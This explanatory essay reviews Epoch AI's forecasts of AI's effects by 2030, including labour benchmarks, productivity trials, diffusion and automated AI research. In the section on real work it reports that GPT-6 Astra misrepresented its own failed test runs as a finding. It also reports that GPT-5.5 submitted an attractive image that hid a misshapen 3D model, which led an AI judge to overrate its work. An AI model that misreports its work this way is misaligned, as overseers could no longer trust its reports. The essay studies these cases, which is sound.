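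AI had already overtaken conventional methods in weather prediction when Epoch wrote its report, and could beat them by 10–30% on variables such as temperature and wind. The GenCast model produced a forecast in eight minutes on one chip, while leading conventional methods took hours on a supercomputer. But AI has not replaced conventional simulations, because it learns from historical records that those simulations helped to reconstruct. Epoch expects the next gains to come from better data and from predicting rare events such as hurricanes.

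### From test scores to paid work

The tasks that are easiest to score are often not the most important. Epoch AI made this criticism of AI forecasting in June 2026, writing that the trends lean heavily on "easy-to-measure things". Developers may also train their models to do well on the tests.

The Remote Labor Index is meant to avoid this by using real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and product design. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best score was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. It had risen to 15.8% by the time the Center for AI Safety published *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Some of the early rise came from better software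 around the models, including a second agent that criticises the first one's work.

Applying Epoch's method to only the first and last scores gives a rough projection, which is not Epoch's own. The odds of success rose about 27-fold in a little over a year. If they keep rising at that rate, the index will reach 95% in late 2027. Two points are a poor basis for a curve, and the remaining projects may be harder in ways that the earlier ones were not. Still, anyone who trusts the method for FrontierMath should also take this projection seriously.

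The index also shows why such work is hard to score automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. For one project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, although its actual 3D model was misshapen.

Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The criteria they met may have been the easier ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then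 presented these failures as a finding about the models.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard for an employee. The test is small and was done at one institute. It is also somewhat biased against automation, because Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it. If Epoch removes each task that AI learns to do, the remaining tasks will always look hard to automate.

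### The trials behind the 10–20% figure

Epoch makes the modest forecast that AI assistants will raise scientists' productivity by at least 10–20% in work that involves no experiments. The full report lists this gain among its claims about 2030, but the web summary says that assistants will "eventually" bring it about.

The figure comes from studies of programmers. Of the seven that Epoch cites, six found gains of 20–70% in speed or output and one found a 20% slowdown. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2025) ran field experiments with nearly 5,000 programmers at three companies, and those with access to GitHub's Copilot assistant completed 26% more tasks. The slowdown comes from METR's trial, in which 16 experienced developers worked on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster.

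The results don't necessarily conflict. An assistant helps less when a programmer already knows the code, and Cui and colleagues found the largest gains among less experienced programmers. But METR's trial is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. Epoch acknowledges that this trial may have been the most thorough of the seven but still starts from a 20% gain, betting that newer tools would do better.

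METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), gives the bet some support. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers withheld from the study tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which also makes the gain hard to measure.

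Even a clear gain on individual tasks would be smaller across a whole job. A biologist who spends half the week on desk work and does that work 20% faster would get about 9% more done overall.

### The objection that use lags behind capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's diffusion, or spread into ordinary use, will take decades, however quickly the models improve. They compare it with electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came only when they redesigned their factories and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also think headline adoption figures are misleading. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

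The essay appeared five months before Epoch's report, so it is an objection to such forecasts in general. Some readers similarly complained that the report confuses what AI can do with how widely people will use it.

That description of the report is unfair, because Epoch AI rates each field on four obstacles to deployment: unreliable results, difficulty fitting AI into existing workflows, cost, and a shortage of specialist data.

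| Field | Reliability | Workflow | Cost | Specialist data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | manageable | manageable | manageable | manageable |
| Mathematics | probably manageable | unclear | manageable | probably manageable |
| Predicting molecules | likely barrier | manageable | manageable | likely barrier |
| Desk research in biology | possible barrier | probably manageable | manageable | probably manageable |
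| Weather prediction | unclear | manageable | probably manageable | probably manageable |

Software does best because programmers can check most results quickly and mistakes usually do little harm. A wrong prediction about a molecule may waste weeks of laboratory work, and improving the model also requires data from experiments. Mathematics got a question mark for workflow because mathematicians might have to start formalising their proofs to keep up with AI's output. This would be much less of an obstacle if models could do the formalising themselves.

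The ratings don't measure how long any of the obstacles will last, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute. Epoch gives a timetable only for drugs. A new drug typically takes eight years to get through trials and approval, so most drugs that regulators approve in 2030 will have entered trials by 2025. A drug that entered trials in December 2026 would typically reach patients around the end of 2034.

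AI could also help more drug candidates pass clinical trials. About half fail in each of the three phases, so about one in eight passes them all. If better design raised the success rate in each phase to 60%, about one in five would pass. The research before trials takes even longer than the trials themselves. One study that Epoch cites found a median of 28 years between the start of work on a new biological target and the first clinical trial. AI might speed up much of that work.

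Epoch also checks whether there would be enough chips for AI to do the world's remote work. About three billion people work a third of the time, and around a quarter of their tasks could be done remotely. At one per worker, those tasks would take 250 million H100-equivalents, out of a projected 600 million. Epoch expects about half the total to serve inference, so remote work would use five-sixths of that half. This estimate spreads demand evenly over the day. If half the world's workers were working at once, their remote tasks would take 375 million, more than the half meant for inference. But Epoch assumes elsewhere that a virtual worker needs only about a tenth of an H100. So there would probably be enough chips, though employers might not be ready to use them.

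### How fast AI is spreading

Some Epoch staff expect diffusion to be much faster than the report suggests. In a 2025 podcast about AI over the following 15 years, Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data and trends, extend the trends further than Epoch had before. They discuss economic growth of 10% a year by 2035 and say that their forecasting breaks down by 2040. Their nearer-term predictions have done well. They expected AI to largely solve one famous problem in mathematics or physics by 2030, and thought it could be the Riemann hypothesis.

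They argue that AI is spreading "extraordinarily fast" because people already have the product. When a developer adds a new ability to ChatGPT, hundreds of millions of users have it the next day. AI can also build whatever software a company needs to start using it. They also argue that firms that keep paying people to check the output will lose customers to cheaper rivals whose work looks the same. Sevilla and Edelman don't fully agree on this last point, since one of them expects engineers to keep reviewing most code.

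Revenue growth supports them on the speed of adoption. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 16-fold between the start of 2025 and August 2026, and few technologies have found paying customers so quickly. But generative AI as a whole was still earning less than 0.2% of world output in mid-2026. Revenue is only a rough guide to use, because much use is free and some spending is on trials that companies will abandon.

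Hong and colleagues suggest another reason the economic effects are still small: the models aren't good enough yet. Work that meets 65% of the criteria still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, so it may save little time. Once a model reaches the full standard, employers can hand over the whole task. If that is right, a long period of small effects could end quite suddenly, without the decades of reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

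Epoch, for example, partly automated the making of basic charts when Fable 5.1 became able to produce an acceptable one on most first attempts. But an AI research institute is an unusually easy case, because its staff follow new models closely and a bad chart does little harm. The slower timetable is more plausible for hospitals and banks, which have to satisfy regulators and have far more to lose from a mistake.

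## Automating AI research and the limit set by experiments

An AI developer can start using a new model before releasing it, while a hospital may take years to adopt it. If models become good at AI research, developers can use each one to build the next one sooner, and a forecast based on past growth rates will be too low.

Epoch AI leaves rapid automation of AI research out of its main forecast. *AI in 2030* assumes that new algorithms and compute complement each other, much as tasks do in its model of the economy, and that companies will automate AI research alongside other work rather than well ahead of it. But Epoch says rapid automation of AI research is difficult to rule out, and calls it a key way in which progress could be faster than projected.

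Faster research doesn't directly produce chips or power stations, so the compute forecast could still be right. But the capability forecasts would be wrong, because models would reach a given score earlier and with less compute.

### The feedback loop

Some forecasters expect a "software-only singularity", in which better algorithms make AI improve ever faster even if the supply of chips stays the same. Epoch cites the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, as an example. A better algorithm lets AI do more research on the same chips, so the next improvement comes sooner.

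Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose that software efficiency, the amount of work a given set of chips can do, grows in proportion to R^r, where R is all the research done so far. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but it also doubles the AI workforce. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

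2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many would fit into about 20 months, which is why people call it a singularity, although physical limits would stop the process long before then. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the feedback loop fades.

Epoch has an economic reason for not making this loop its main scenario. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs. By their figures, explicit research and development (R&D) accounts for about 20% of recent growth in US labour productivity. Labour productivity accounts for about half of GDP growth, so R&D accounts for about a tenth. Giving workers more equipment and other capital has contributed two and a half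 times as much as R&D.

Erdil and Barnett also think research is harder to automate than it looks. A researcher has to reason well, but also has to carry out long projects and keep track of a lot of context. By the time a model can do the whole job, it should be able to do most other jobs too.

This is a good argument about where AI's economic value will come from, but a weaker one about how fast AI will improve. A developer can speed up its research without automating a researcher's whole job, and has reason to even if research contributes little to GDP. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that use of coding agents was growing faster among the company's researchers than on its other teams.

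### The experiment bottleneck

The simple loop leaves out experiments. Developers can run many copies of an AI researcher, but someone still has to test their ideas, and large tests need a lot of chips. This is the experiment bottleneck, a limit on research speed set by the compute or time that experiments need, however many researchers there are.

A standard production function shows how much the bottleneck matters:

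Y = [½L^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is research output, L is labour (human and AI) and K is compute for experiments. All three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. When σ is 0, the scarcer input sets the output.

The figures below are an illustration with compute held fixed, not a forecast.

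| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10x the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x |
| 1 | 3.2x | no limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6x | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the labour brings four-fifths of the gain that unlimited labour could. Even at 1, the bottleneck weakens the feedback loop a lot, because doubling the AI workforce raises output by only 41%. The r = 2 case, which would otherwise lead to a singularity, then has doublings that all take the same time. Below 1, the loop must eventually slow down unless compute grows.

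Equal weights for labour and compute are a reasonable guess, since Epoch AI estimates that compute makes up about half the cost of developing a frontier model. OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 also supports this guess, because more of it went to experiments than to final training runs. Developers would be unlikely to spend that much on experiments if clever people could easily do without them. But the elasticity can't be inferred from spending shares, because it depends on how output would change if labour became far more abundant.

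Published estimates of the elasticity vary widely. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two versions of their model give elasticities of about 2.6 and roughly zero.

The first version counts all research compute equally, while the second adjusts for the growth of the leading models, on the view that useful experiments have to grow with them. A lab with a hundred times more chips can't run many more experiments if each one needs a hundred times more compute. The choice between them therefore depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in a large model. Data from four companies can't settle that, especially as none of them had ever increased its research labour tenfold while its compute stayed the same.

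Compute is also growing, and OpenAI's has been quadrupling every year. With four times the compute and an elasticity of 0.5, output is 1.6 times its starting level with the original labour and 5.7 times with ten times as much labour. The extra labour now multiplies output by 3.6, twice as much as when compute was fixed. If compute growth slows late in the decade, automated research would slow too, unless labour can replace compute more easily than this example assumes.

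### Better experiments and human judgement

One objection to Epoch's forecast is that it underrates automation, because AI can choose better experiments and so learn more from the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in *TasteVal* (2026) on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

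In the production function, this is equivalent to having 2.3 times as much compute. With ten times the labour and an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise to 3.7 times its original level instead of 1.8 times. The advantage may not carry over to a frontier laboratory, where experiments can be much larger and the researchers know their own systems well. Still, choosing experiments was expected to be one of the last things people did better than AI, so the result weakens the case for a fixed limit.

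The opposite objection is that even Epoch's cautious position overrates automation, because judgement will remain scarce along with compute. Epoch's interviews with AI researchers partly support this. Several interviewees expected AI to carry out substantial implementation work within five years, but to compete with them on planning and research ideas only later. Epoch adds that agents would have to be extremely reliable before they could allocate large amounts of compute. GPT-6 Astra did little harm when it mistook failed runs for a finding in Epoch's trial, but the same mistake in a large training experiment could waste weeks of scarce chip time.

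Epoch's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) sorts AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. This makes it easier to see which parts agents are doing. OpenAI applied the scheme to the tokens its researchers' agents produced. Between January and August 2026, use rose in every category, notably for technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. Token counts understate planning, since an important decision may take one sentence. But OpenAI says people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue.

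### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as a day. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or less than an hour of a person's, so this ratio doesn't measure how much faster research was going. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record that month, but the company's compute had grown a lot too, so it's unclear how much the agents contributed.

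OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress, and one episode suggests that compute was already scarce. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59%, but researchers' increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other experiments to run. Some of those experiments may have been of little value, but idle chips would have been much stronger evidence against the view that compute is a bottleneck.

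More recently, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) emphasizes that the results were uneven. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for inference.

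In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still involved at least one human intervention. This fits what Epoch's interviewees expected, although implementation is improving faster than a five-year timetable requires.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

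A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). It may be consistent with the October report. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a developer needs ever more research effort to maintain the same rate of progress, and AI may be supplying that effort. But an interview about new products is weaker evidence than an index, and Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't quantify AI's contribution.

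### Faster code and faster researchers

Anthropic's programmers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Thomas Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

The inference depends on how coding combines with the rest of the job. Suppose coding used to take half a researcher's time, and each project needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could complete only twice as many projects, and so would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that other work limits output less strictly than this. But researchers may also write much more code per project when coding takes less time. One reader who discussed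 Kwa's estimate described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone the same goal. In this pilot experiment, METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This is the gain over an older model, so the total benefit of using AI could be larger. However, a script's running time is easy to measure, and progress on most research questions is not.

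### The acceleration at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up a whole laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

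Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

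METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. But it found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. At this stage the speed-up came from people working with AI.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's released models could read their scores as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including the company's internal models makes that reading much harder to defend. The size of the effect also surprised informed observers such as the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

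If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have increased research labour by far more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms, so if compute growth hasn't changed, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Better algorithms depend on both labour and experiments. With equal weights on the two and an elasticity of 1 between them, labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12x.

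The same reasoning can be used to test how much the need for experiments limits progress. The calculation below, which is not METR's or Cotra's, assumes that algorithms accounted for half of progress before the acceleration, that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and that experimental compute grew no faster than before. It leaves out Cotra's correction for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms due to AI | Labour needed if σ = 1 | Labour needed if σ = 0.5 |
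|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | 2.4x | 6x | impossible |
| 1.4x | 1.6x | 2.7x | 4.6x |

METR's main estimate is thus incompatible with an elasticity of 0.5, unless AI has also made experiments more efficient, as *TasteVal* suggests it can. The lower estimate is compatible with a fairly tight bottleneck. What the estimates imply about the bottleneck depends largely on which explanation of the gap between 1.9x and 1.4x is right.

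A past doubling also doesn't guarantee another. Cotra explains that the faster pace is hard to sustain because the number of human staff is still growing at roughly the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain it. The same post warns that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether a shortage of experimental compute is likely to slow Anthropic down.
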